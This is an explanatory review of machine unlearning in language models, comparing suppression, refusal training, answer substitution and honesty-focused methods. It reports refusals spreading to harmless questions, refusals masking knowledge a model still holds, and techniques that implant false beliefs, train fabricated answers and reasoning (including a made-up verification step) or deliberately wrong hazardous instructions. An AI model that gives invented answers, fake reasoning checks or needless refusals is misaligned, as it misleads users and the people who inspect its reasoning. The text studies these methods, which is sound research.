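# When to Replace Knowledge in a Language Model and When to Erase It

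## What it means to replace knowledge instead of erasing it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer contains or outputs some chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. It has become its own research field for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and in the process they learn facts, stories, names and instructions, including some that their developers would prefer they had not. Some unlearning methods try to remove the knowledge without putting anything in its place. Others train the model to give a different answer, such as a fluent reply naming the wrong city when a user asks where a real person was born.

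### Why forgetting is difficult

Developers mostly want a model to forget for reasons of privacy, copyright or safety. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers and describes all three. Attackers can extract personal details that a model memorised, rights holders can sue over protected works in the training data, and a model may have learned things that help someone do harm. European law also gives developers a reason to remove data. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Machine learning researchers often take this to cover trained models as well as datasets, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this reading is still debated.

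A language model consists of billions of numerical parameters, and training on any one text shifts a great many of them slightly. The model has no separate record of the text that could be deleted as easily as a record in a database. Bogen and colleagues explain that nobody can cleanly locate a specific training example in the parameters and take it out. A developer can instead remove the text from the training data and train a new model from scratch.

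Retraining a model from scratch takes a lot of computation. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a small model, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours to train, or about 21 years on a single graphics processor. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) made it stop recalling the Harry Potter novels with roughly one GPU-hour of further training. Deletion requests also keep arriving, and even a developer who handled them in batches would have to discard a finished model each time.

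The texts or question-and-answer pairs that the model should forget are the *forget set*. The *retain set* holds the examples on which it should stay as good as before, in principle all the rest of the training data. The imagined model that trained on the retain set alone is the *never-trained model*, and unlearning is often judged by closeness to it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the standard as

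$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

$\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, and $\Theta_R$ is a model trained only on the retain set. Training involves chance, so the formula compares the distribution $\mathcal{L}$ of models each procedure might produce. $\mathrm{Dist}$ is some measure of the difference between the two distributions, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. Exact unlearning requires the distributions to be identical, which large models rarely achieve.

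Not all researchers hold to this standard. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) still treats the retrained model as the ideal, but *LACUNA* (2026) lists four practical criteria: answers on the forget set should differ substantially from the originals, the change should extend to paraphrases, answers on the retain set should stay similar, and the method should require fewer resources than retraining. A model that produces gibberish about the forget set could meet these criteria, even though a model never trained on that set would not produce gibberish. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the stricter standard and call most other methods suppression, editing or alignment, but most papers use the term more loosely.

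The never-trained model can still state a fact from the forget set if the fact also appears in the retain set, as Yoon and colleagues note. Otherwise, it may guess. For example, if asked for the occupations of the parents of an author it has never read about, it may well invent two plausible jobs. A model that invents an answer can therefore be closer to the never-trained model than one that declines to answer, which is part of the appeal of replacing knowledge.

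### The ways to forget, in symbols and in words

A language model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability $p_\theta(x)$ to any text $x$, by multiplying together the probabilities it gives to each successive word or word fragment. Ordinary training raises $\log p_\theta(x)$ for the texts in the training data. Unlearning after training usually combines two losses, quantities that training tries to make small. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, write the common form as

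$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget set}}[\mathcal{L}_f] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain set}}[\mathcal{L}_r]$$

The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ penalises damage to other knowledge, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss $\mathcal{L}_f$. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into suppression, refusal and substitution.

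**Suppression** minimises $\log p_\theta(x)$ for texts $x$ in the forget set. This reverses ordinary training, making the original answer less likely without determining what the model says instead. Suppose the model gives the true next word a probability of 0.8. Lowering this to 0.01 frees 0.79 of probability, which can go to a sensible alternative, a near miss or a stray symbol. Also, $\log p$ has no lower limit, so training keeps rewarding further damage after the answer has gone. A popular refinement called negative preference optimization uses a loss that levels off as the answer becomes unlikely. Even so, when Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) used it to make a model forget fictional authors in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, the model answered one question about a father's profession with a string of broken word fragments.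 Part of the problem is that most words in a forgotten sentence don't express the fact being removed. *What Should LLMs Forget* separates the "knowledge tokens" that do from the ordinary language around them, which a model needs for everything else.

Suppression is often an attempt at *erasure*, meaning unlearning that aims to remove knowledge without putting a replacement fact in its place, but it may not achieve it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes different levels of unlearning. At the lowest level, the model only stops producing the material under normal prompting. At higher levels, the knowledge is weaker inside the model, and at the highest, the model behaves like one that never saw the data. The survey places most of these suppression methods at the lowest level.

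**Refusal training** maximises $\log p_\theta(r \mid q)$, the log-probability of a refusal $r$ given a question $q$ about the forget set. The refusal might be "I don't know" or "I cannot provide information on that." This gives the developer control over the reply, but the objective contains no term that removes the underlying knowledge. The model can also start refusing harmless questions on related topics. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses such questions about *Fantastic Beasts* after unlearning Harry Potter.

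**Substitution** maximises $\log p_\theta(\tilde a \mid q)$, where $\tilde a$ is a plausible alternative to the true answer $a$. A variant raises $\log p_\theta(\tilde x)$ for rewritten passages $\tilde x$. Papers also call this counterfactual tuning. Mekala and colleagues had the model itself write several alternatives for each question, so that a fictional author's father, in truth a civil engineer, became a florist in one version and a dentist in another. They then minimised

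$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde a\mid q)}{p_0(\tilde a\mid q)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(a\mid q)}{p_0(a\mid q)}\right)$$

together with a retain loss. In this formula $p_0$ is the model before unlearning, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the push. The loss falls as the alternative gains on the true answer, relative to where both began. Both halves turned out to matter. On a test that compares the result with a never-trained model, where a score above 0.05 counts as success, the full objective scored 0.74. With the push against the true answer left out, the score was effectively zero. Teaching the new answer did not by itself dislodge the old one.

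Synthetic document finetuning is a way to replace knowledge using whole documents. A developer chooses a claim, has a language model write thousands of documents that treat it as true, and trains the target model on them much as if they were ordinary web pages, so that it comes to act as if the claim were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) begin with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim holds, including background and consequences. One of their claims was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F. From the universe context they generate documents such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and revise each draft. They train on 40,000 of these documents, each with a tag in front, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. Without the tag and the mixing, the model brings up the claim when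 answering unrelated questions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports using 10,000 documents per fact. The technique can implant any kind of belief, and it counts as unlearning only when the new claim displaces knowledge that someone wants the model to stop using.

**Leaving the data out** happens before training. The model is trained with the ordinary objective, maximising $\log p_\theta(x)$, but only on the retain set. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology with possible weapons uses. A keyword list flagged any document with two or more blocked terms. In the stricter version, they dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In the other, a small classifier reviewed flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored some of them. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from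 scratch, and filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. To the extent that the filter catches everything, this method comes closest to producing a model never trained on the unwanted data, but it can't be applied to a model that already exists.

### One request, four targets

*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) argues that an unlearning target should specify both its scope and the response the model gives after unlearning. The response matters more for some targets than for others. The answers in this table are invented examples.

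| Question about the target | Suppression | Refusal training | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novel's plot: who killed the colonel? | Another character's name, or a broken sentence | "I don't know that book." | "Nobody did. The colonel fell from a horse." |
| A private phone number: how can I ring this person? | A jumble of digits, or a number close to the real one | "I don't have a number for them." | A well-formed number that is not theirs |
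| An outdated fact: is Vioxx a good painkiller? | Repeated symbols, or an arbitrary description | "I don't know about that drug." | "No. It came off the market because of heart risks." |
| A hazardous procedure: how does this step work? | Garbled instructions | "I can't help with that." | Clear instructions that do not work |

Fiction is the easy case, where a story can go many ways. Eldan and Russinovich's altered model completed a sentence about Harry Potter's two best friends with a talking cat and a dragon. That answer does little harm, although it would mislead a student writing an essay on the books.

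A phone number is easy to replace because any string of digits of the right length looks plausible, but a working replacement may belong to a stranger, who then gets the calls. Suppressing the real number is also risky, because the model may output a version with one wrong digit, which reveals most of the real number.

Gu and colleagues give the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that was taken off the market because of severe cardiovascular risks. After unlearning with a method that scrambles the model's internal activations on the forget set, the model fabricated a description of the drug. After negative preference optimization, it produced repeated tokens. Of the targets in the table, only an outdated fact has a true substitute. Replacing the old fact with the current one is close to what Qiu and colleagues describe as model editing, which starts from a known target answer, whereas unlearning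 doesn't need one. A disputed fact can't be replaced this way, because the parties disagree about the correct answer.

The purpose of replacing knowledge of a hazardous procedure may be to make the model give wrong instructions, because a would-be attacker who follows them loses time and materials. But the model cannot distinguish attackers from other people who ask.

### What decides each case

Whether replacement suits a piece of knowledge depends on whether a consistent substitute exists, whether the law or the affected party requires the model to lose the knowledge or only to stop stating it, and who the substitute misleads.

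Consistency depends on *interconnection*, or how much of the model's other knowledge implies the target, depends on it or shares entities with it. Hardly anything follows from a private phone number, but a great deal follows from a law of physics. Slocum and colleagues ask, for example, whether the length of a year on Earth would also change if gravity followed an inverse cube law. Anyone writing the substitute has to settle such questions or leave them to chance. Ye and colleagues warn of *knowledge conflict*, in which substitute answers contradict one another, openly or by implication. They also warn of *hallucination spillover*, in which training on false answers makes the model invent more answers to unrelated questions. Gu and colleagues say that substitution methods tend to rely on the structure around particular named entities, so they do not extend naturally to a broad field such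 as hazardous biology.

Removing information from a model is different from stopping the model from outputting it, and doing one does not ensure the other. A model retrained without a phone number could still generate it, and the number may remain in a model that never gives it. Bogen and colleagues observe that a request to delete someone's training data may have nothing to do with what the model outputs. A copyright complaint about a generated text, by contrast, depends on how closely that text resembles the original. Yoon and colleagues accept that suppressing an answer is often enough when the aim is only to control outputs, and replacing the answer does at least that much. Where a law requires the data itself to be removed from the model, training the model to give a new answer would probably not comply.

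Invented substitutes can mislead a *legitimate user*, someone who asks for a lawful and harmless purpose and relies on the answer. Gu and colleagues class these substitutes as dishonest because they mislead such a user more than an admission of uncertainty would. Mekala and colleagues leave open whether an unlearned model should say "I don't know" or behave like a never-trained model, which may make things up. Their method trains on several alternatives, partly so that the model does not become confident in any one of them, and they suggest filtering out low-confidence answers afterwards. This approach might be adequate for a novelist working on a plot, but it is harder to accept for a patient asking about a drug or a laboratory safety officer who happens to ask the same question as an attacker.

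## The case for giving the model another answer

The argument for substitution is that an unlearned model should behave like one that was never trained on the forget set. That model would probably guess when asked about the material. On this view, unlearning should produce plausible wrong answers, and it has missed its goal if the model responds with gibberish or stock refusals.

### What a never-trained model says

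Most of the evidence comes from TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, whom no model can have read about beforehand. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on all the pairs, and another on the pairs left after removing 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They then apply unlearning to the first copy and use the second as a stand-in for the never-trained model.

*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi on 30 June 1975. The true answer is Hina Ameen. The stand-in replied "Anaya Jehangir", an invented name that suits the birthplace. After negative preference optimization, the suppression method described earlier, the model replied "HinaAmeen", which is the true name without the space. A model steered towards refusals replied that the name "is not provided". Kim and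 colleagues accept that refusals may be desirable for safety, but hold that they depart from the goal of unlearning.

Mekala and colleagues hold that a language model should, at a minimum, answer coherently and in keeping with the question, even if it has never encountered the person it is asked about and has to invent the details. They count any failure to do so as a loss of ability. They also see a privacy risk, because strange output on a single topic suggests that someone has altered the model on that topic.

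### Control over the reply

Substitution also lets the developer decide what the user will read. Ye and colleagues, who are critical of substitution, think this control may explain its growing popularity. They point out that suppression places no explicit constraint on the output, and that a model trained to refuse some questions can start refusing unrelated ones.

Suppression can damage a model's unrelated answers. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), a model trained with gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training, answered every question by repeating the word "always", including questions about real authors and general knowledge. Suppression can also fail less visibly. It penalises the exact wording of the original answer, so a model that begins its sentence differently may still arrive at the forgotten fact. Kim and colleagues explain the reappearance of Hina Ameen's name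 this way.

The evidence against refusal training is more mixed. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to say it didn't know the answers to questions about 20 real people. Its utility score on questions about other people fell from 0.61 to zero. The refusals spread because questions about different people look much alike, and the usual retain loss keeps the right answer probable without making the refusal less probable. Mekala and colleagues add that a stock refusal is very different from anything the model would have said in reply to the question, so training has to change the model more. One of their refusal-trained models answered a question about a father's profession with "hh alloof. hopefully."

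But this problem has remedies. Yuan and colleagues added a loss that penalises refusals on the retain set, and the utility score recovered to 0.53 without any reduction in forgetting. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports refusals, or broken fragments of them, in only 4.2% of 4,000 answers to questions close to the forgotten topics. The rate was 9% for questions related to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland, so refusals still spread to some related questions. The argument from control is therefore good against crude suppression but weaker against careful refusal training.

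### From inverted facts to Alternate Preference Optimization

The Harry Potter experiment of 2023 already used substitution. In *MEOW*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied it to individual facts. They distinguished "hard" unlearning, which leads to refusals or nonsense, from "soft" unlearning, which leads to wrong but understandable answers. They preferred the soft kind because they expected the hard kind to make a general-purpose chatbot worse for its users.

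In their method, another language model writes several "inverted facts" that contradict the original answer. The researchers then measure how well the target model already remembers each one by giving it the opening of the answer and counting how many words of its continuation match the rest. They keep the inverted facts with the highest or the lowest scores and fine-tune the model on those in the ordinary way, with no retain set. The aim was to weaken the model's memory of the original answer by exposing it to many conflicting versions. With 10% of the TOFU authors in the forget set, the resulting model scored 0.63 on the benchmark's test of similarity to the stand-in, above the pass mark of 0.05. Its general utility dropped from 0.62 to 0.51.

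Alternate Preference Optimization (AltPO), the method of Mekala and colleagues described earlier, adds a penalty on the true answer. The model writes its own alternatives, five for each question. These can be poor. In one example in the paper, two of the five are identical, and Mekala and colleagues warn that a model that follows instructions badly may include the original fact in its alternatives. Alternatives written by a model that had not been trained on TOFU worked about equally well.

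AltPO's forget loss, set out earlier, depends on $m$, the log-probability that an alternative answer has gained relative to the true answer since training began. The slope of the loss with respect to $m$ is $-2\sigma(-\beta m)$, which is −1 at the start, when $m$ is 0. With $\beta=0.1$, the slope shrinks to about −0.09 by the time $m$ reaches 30. The push therefore fades once the alternative is well ahead, whereas in gradient ascent it never does.

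These are the results for Llama 2 7B with 10% of the authors in the forget set:

| Model | Similarity to the stand-in | Sensible replies about forgotten authors | General utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | below 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Stand-in | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

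The first column of figures gives p-values from a statistical test of whether two models differ in how strongly they favour true answers over false ones. A value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference, so a lead of 0.74 over 0.68 means very little. AltPO's real advantage over suppression is in the next column, where another language model judged whether each reply made sense. That judge accepted coherent refusals, so refusal training lost points for broken replies, not for refusing. When the forget set contained only 1% of the authors, refusal training scored a perfect 1.00 and AltPO scored 0.83.

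The number of alternatives also matters. The similarity score was 0.06 with one alternative per question (barely a pass), 0.74 with five, and 0.25 with ten. More alternatives made the model less confident in its replies. The average probability it gave them fell from 0.87 with one alternative to 0.65 with ten, compared with 0.89 for the stand-in. Lower confidence was one purpose of using several alternatives, but it makes the model less like the stand-in, which was confident even about people who weren't in its training data.

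Two other results are reasons for some caution. On the newer Llama 3.2 3B, AltPO passed the main similarity test at 0.51 but clearly failed a second one, which compares how clean the text of the replies is. AltPO also barely forgets without its penalty on the true answer, which is puzzling because MEOW has no such penalty and passed. MEOW's training may have changed the model more, since it reduced utility a good deal and AltPO without the penalty didn't reduce it at all.

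### Replacing the reasoning as well

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and a forgotten fact can turn up in the working even when the answer leaves it out. Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, extend substitution to both parts. Their method has four steps:

1. The original model receives a forget question with its true answer and writes a plausible wrong one. The prompt tells it to change every fact and not to exceed the original length.
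2. The model receives the wrong answer with the label "true answer" and writes a short, confident line of reasoning that leads to it.
3. Ordinary fine-tuning on these responses gives the model a warm start.
4. In each later round, the current model answers the forget questions again. Training then favours the prepared response over whatever the model has just produced.

The preference loss in the fourth step is

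$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log p_\theta(y_c\mid q)-\frac{\beta}{|y_t|}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid q)-\gamma\right)$$

where $y_c$ is the prepared reasoning and answer, $y_t$ is the model's latest attempt, $|y|$ is the length of a response and $\gamma$ is a margin that the first has to win by. Dividing by length stops long responses from dominating. Unlike AltPO's loss, this one makes no reference to the original model $p_0$, because Li and colleagues did not want to anchor the new model to one that still holds the fact. The full objective also includes ordinary training on $y_c$ and a retain loss. Fresh attempts in each round proved important, and forgetting was much weaker when the researchers used a fixed set.

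One of their questions asks for a male author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992. The original answer is Wei-Jun Chen. The replacement answer is Shun-Lin Kao, and its reasoning includes a step to "confirm the birth date", which reports a match, and a list of some of his books. Both the name and the check are made up, but a reader who inspects the reasoning to see whether the answer is sound would find the check reassuring.

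Li and colleagues tested the method on a version of TOFU with reasoning added, and then on 260 questions about public figures. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open reasoning model, had answered each of these questions correctly twice, and half of them were put in the forget set. Accuracy on that half fell from 80% to 32%, while accuracy on the other half stayed at about 80%. A score for how much of the fact leaked into the reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.44. Results on a second model were similar. This is a good balance between forgetting and retention, but 32% accuracy on the forget set is well short of the "completely removing" in the paper's abstract.

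The rival methods did worse on balance. Training only the final answer to be a refusal cut accuracy on the forget set to 5%, but the leakage score remained at 0.64 and accuracy on the retain set fell to 10%. On the TOFU version, every refusal-trained model also scored zero on a test of school mathematics, while CiPO kept nearly all of the original ability. Those zeros are hard to interpret, because the refusal-trained models' scores for mathematics, general knowledge and language quality are close to those of a published starting model that Li and colleagues rejected because it had collapsed. They report using their own starting model throughout, which had not collapsed, so the training may have been too harsh. *REDaCT* (2026) reports that a later refusal method for reasoning models made them forget the answers completely and refuse coherently every time, which makes it doubtful that refusal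 is inherently unstable in such models.

### Whether a refusal gives the deletion away

Li and colleagues also argue that refusing is itself a privacy risk. If a model answers questions about most people but refuses for one, an observer can infer that someone asked for that person's data to be removed. Li and colleagues don't test this, but Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) do in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*. They found that an outsider who could only exchange text with a model could identify which entities it had unlearned and reconstruct up to 95% of the forgotten questions. They give the example of a clinical assistant that no longer links a patient to HIV treatment. If it refuses only questions that mention both, the refusal reveals the link.

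This is probably the best practical argument for a plausible answer, at least for secrets, but it has limits. Au and colleagues tested refusal and suppression methods but no substitution method, so they did not show that false answers are harder to detect. A refusal stands out only if the model would normally have answered, so a model that declines all questions about private medical history reveals little by declining one more. False answers can stand out too. If a model answers detailed questions about Daniel Defoe's novels correctly but gets his year of birth wrong, someone who checks the date may suspect interference.

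### Whether a good model would make something up

The argument for substitution relies too heavily on the never-trained model, which nobody can observe for a real system. Qiu and colleagues conclude that it cannot serve as a direct reference for large language models. They adopt a looser goal instead, that the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve everything else. That goal doesn't specify how the model should word its reply. Yuan and colleagues go further and say that nobody can predict how the ideal model would respond.

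When tested, the TOFU stand-in does make things up. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o judge its replies, and it classed 74% as hallucinations. But the stand-in learned about its authors from as many as 3,960 questions that all came with answers, so this training gave it no practice in admitting ignorance. Its guesses may reflect that training more than a general tendency of models that lack a fact. If a developer has taught a chatbot to say when it does not recognise a name, a version never trained on the erased material would probably say so, and refusal would then be the faithful imitation.

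The stand-in is also imperfect in the other direction. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that the stand-in often correctly answers questions it was never trained on, including some that would be hard to guess. The authors in TOFU resemble one another, and the stand-in may have learned the pattern. A method can therefore match the stand-in closely and still state some of the facts it was meant to remove.

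Developers also should not want an unlearned model to do everything a never-trained model would do, such as invent answers. Whether or not it is honest to train a model to invent answers, developers otherwise try to reduce this fault. Yuan and colleagues point out that a person who has asked for deletion and then sees a wrong answer cannot tell whether unlearning or an ordinary error caused it. If other people believe the answer, that person may have to publish the truth to correct it. Yuan and colleagues recommend that unlearned models avoid the subject or show ignorance.

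A model may not need training on substitute answers to behave like the stand-in. The method of Kim and colleagues uses none. For each forgotten word, it finds the layer at which that word becomes the leading candidate, and trains the model so that its internal state there no longer points towards the word. The later layers then produce whatever they would have produced otherwise. Asked about the geology author from Karachi, the treated model replied "Anaya Jehangir", the same invented name the stand-in gave. The never-trained-model argument, if it holds, therefore supports giving a plausible reply, but not necessarily training on false ones.

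### From invented authors to other targets

The AltPO and MEOW experiments used only invented authors, and the AltPO and CiPO papers both acknowledge that their methods would need adapting for anything other than question-and-answer facts. Invented authors are unusually well suited to substitution because hardly anything else in the model depends on what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father did for a living, and no real user needs to know. The model also learned the fact from brief fine-tuning, whereas facts about the real world may recur in thousands of documents.

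The results are mildly encouraging for fiction, because a novel's characters are invented too. But a publisher probably cares about whether the model can reproduce long passages of the text, and short questions do not test that.

The evidence on real people is more direct. Ye and colleagues tested AltPO on 200 public figures using Llama 3 8B. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 92% to 28%, the lowest of the seven methods they compared, though AltPO damaged other knowledge more than suppression did. These people are famous, as are those in the CiPO test, which includes a question about when Daniel Defoe was born. Someone who asks a company to delete their data is more likely to be obscure. The model may have seen their details only once or twice, which could make those details easier to replace, and few readers would notice that the replacement was false.

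None of these experiments changed a scientific fact or a technical procedure. Changing one would mean changing many other answers too, and neither AltPO nor CiPO includes a step to make those answers consistent with the new one.

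## The case for admitting ignorance

A model that has forgotten something could tell the user that it doesn't know. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, state the general principle that a language model should say "I don't know" when it knows too little about a topic, instead of inventing an answer. Substitution trains a model to give invented answers on the forget set, which on this view is wrong even if those answers are coherent and the true ones are gone.

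### What honest unlearning requires

Gu and colleagues used this principle to define honest unlearning. They divide honesty into self-knowledge, which means recognising what one knows and doesn't know, and self-expression, which means stating it consistently. An honestly unlearned model keeps its abilities and its honesty on the retain set. On the forget set, it has really lost the knowledge, and its answers acknowledge this even when the user rephrases the question.

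A model is therefore dishonest about the forget set if it confidently reconstructs the forgotten fact, fabricates an explanation or substitute, or admits ignorance and then drops the admission under mild questioning. Because fabricated substitutes count as dishonest, this definition rules out AltPO, MEOW and CiPO, however well they perform. But Gu and colleagues demand consistent answers only for factual and high-risk questions, and accept that varied answers can be harmless in creative work.

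Their other criticism is that substitution doesn't extend well beyond named entities. A person has one birthplace, so a developer can swap it for another without changing the rest of the sentence. Hazardous biology consists mostly of mechanisms and methods that depend on one another, so there is no short list of facts to swap.

Gu and colleagues argue both points but don't test either, since none of the nine methods in their experiments is a substitution method. They instead test whether an unlearned model can be made to admit ignorance reliably.

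### Asking twice

The forget set comes from the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Most of the tests ran on Zephyr 7B, a small open chat model. Multiple-choice questions with four options show how much knowledge is left, and a model that has lost all of it should score about 25%. Another 1,200 questions without options show what the model says when a user asks directly.

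The *rejection rate* is the share of these open questions that the model declines or says it cannot answer. After each refusal, the researchers ask whether the model is really sure it doesn't know. A "yes" or another refusal counts as holding firm. The share of first refusals that hold is the stability of refusal, and the final score is the product:

$$\text{refused in both rounds} = \text{rejection rate} \times \text{stability}$$

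ReVa, the method Gu and colleagues propose, refused 60.86% of the questions at first, and 74.66% of those refusals held, or 45.4% of all questions. Out of 1,200 questions, that is about 730 initial refusals, of which about 545 held.

The follow-up is easy to pass because it doesn't repeat the original question, and a model that habitually answers "yes" would pass. A "no" doesn't reveal the forgotten fact either. The score measures whether the model's answer is consistent with its earlier statement, so it has to be read together with the multiple-choice accuracy.

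Five of the nine are suppression methods. Four of these, including negative preference optimization, ruined the model, which then answered 53 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,591 before unlearning. These models had also learned to avoid the first four positions in multiple-choice questions, which made them look honest on one test. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the models chose it very often, but they chose it about as often when it was replaced with "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options, the rate dropped to about 20%, which is chance.

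Three other methods in the table, RMU, BLUR and ME+GD, scramble the model's internal activations or flatten its predictions on the forget set. They did little damage, but the resulting models rarely admitted ignorance. The last two rows show RMU with a second stage of training.

| Zephyr 7B after | Refused at first | Refused in both rounds | General questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
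| No unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1,591 |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 1,597 |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% | 1,560 |
| ME+GD | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1,496 |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 1,512 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 1,592 |

The ninth method, the improved refusal training of Yuan and colleagues, supports the most common objection to refusals, that they can mask knowledge the model still has. On a second model, with 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice accuracy was 71.1% before this training and 70.7% after. The model refused 15% of the open questions, and only 35% of those refusals held. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar result for TOFU's fictional authors, where the same refusal training scored 61 out of 100 for forgetting on its own and over 80 when combined with a method aimed at the knowledge itself.

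Anyone who holds the honesty view has to accept this objection. "I don't know" is false if the model can pick the right answer from a list. *RefusalBench* (2025) distinguishes refusing because reliable information is lacking from refusing because a policy forbids an answer. If the knowledge is still in the model, only a refusal of the second kind, such as "I can't discuss that", would be true.

### Forgetting first, then saying so

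ReVa therefore starts from a model that RMU has already treated. It has three further steps:

1. The researchers ask this model 20 questions that it could not possibly answer, such as how many neurons there are in the brain of a particular John Smith from Springfield, Illinois. The instructions tell it to admit uncertainty.
2. They record its internal activations just before each reply begins and average them. The result is a direction $\mathbf{r}$ that stands for the state of being about to say "I don't know".
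3. They train the model so that texts from the forget set produce activations close to that direction, and add a heavily weighted retain loss on ordinary text.

The forget loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{forget set}}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert M_\theta(t;x)-c\,\mathbf{r}\big\rVert^2\right]$$

where $M_\theta(t;x)$ is the activation at one chosen layer for word fragment $t$ of text $x$, $L(x)$ is the number of fragments and $c$ is a fixed scale. RMU uses the same formula with a random direction in place of $\mathbf{r}$. Where RMU leaves the model in a meaningless state, ReVa leads it to one from which it already tends to admit ignorance. Training took about 6 minutes on two graphics processors, compared with 211 minutes for refusal training.

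Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 64.7% to 30.6%, fairly close to chance. The order of the steps is essential. When Gu and colleagues left out RMU and trained towards the refusal direction alone, accuracy stayed at 64.7% and the model refused only 2.4% of the open questions. ReVa worked even better on top of BLUR, where the model refused 63.0% of questions in both rounds.

The improvement is real, but the model still fails to admit ignorance on more than a third of the questions when first asked. In a longer test with rephrased follow-up questions, the rejection rate fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth. Gu and colleagues say their measure concerns typical users, not attackers, but a typical user may well ask five times. When a multiple-choice question included "I don't know" as an option, the model chose it less than 10% of the time. The researchers studied only forget sets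 from WMDP and didn't examine whether further training would restore the knowledge.

Refusals can also spread to harmless questions, and Yuan and colleagues' remedy only partly prevents this. On general trivia questions from TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B scored 51% before unlearning, 25% after plain refusal training and 34% with the remedy. Yuan and colleagues suspect that short trivia questions look too much like the forget set. The order of training may matter too. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models that learned to refuse dangerous requests before they learned to admit ignorance lost a good deal of general ability, while models trained in the reverse order kept it. Refusals don't always spread, since ReVa's score on general questions was unchanged.

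### Removing a fact or burying it

There is also a technical argument for the honesty view, which is that substitutes leave the original fact in place. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, describe a model's knowledge as a network of links between subjects and facts, such as the link between the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach and his birthplace, Rantzau. Unlearning removes that link, whereas *obfuscation* leaves it and adds false links, to Berlin, Geneva and other places, that interfere with the true one.

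They express the difference as uncertainty, which they measure by entropy:

$$H=-\sum_y P(y)\ln P(y)$$

Here $y$ runs over the possible answers. Entropy is zero when the model is sure of one answer and highest when all are equally likely. Unlearning succeeds if the model is about as uncertain as the never-trained model. Obfuscation shifts probability from the true answer to a limited number of false ones, so it should leave the model too certain. And if a question rules out the false answers, the model may give the true one again.

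An open question can't reveal this, because any wrong answer looks like success. Sun and colleagues therefore add two kinds of probe. The first is a yes-or-no question, such as "Was Wattenbach born in Rantzau?", which they repeat with false birthplaces, some that appeared in the obfuscation training and some that did not. The second is a multiple-choice question whose five options include the true answer and one of the trained false ones.

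Their own method, DF-MCQ, uses multiple-choice questions for training as well. The model writes 20 passages about the person it is to forget, and a language model turns them into 300 to 400 questions. Training then minimises the distance between the model's probabilities for the options and a flat distribution. For a question with $C$ options, this distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,\text{flat})=\ln C-H(P)$$

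so making it small is the same as making the model as uncertain as possible. Nobody has to supply the right answer, and no refusal appears in the training data. A retain loss keeps the model's answers about 100 celebrities as they were.

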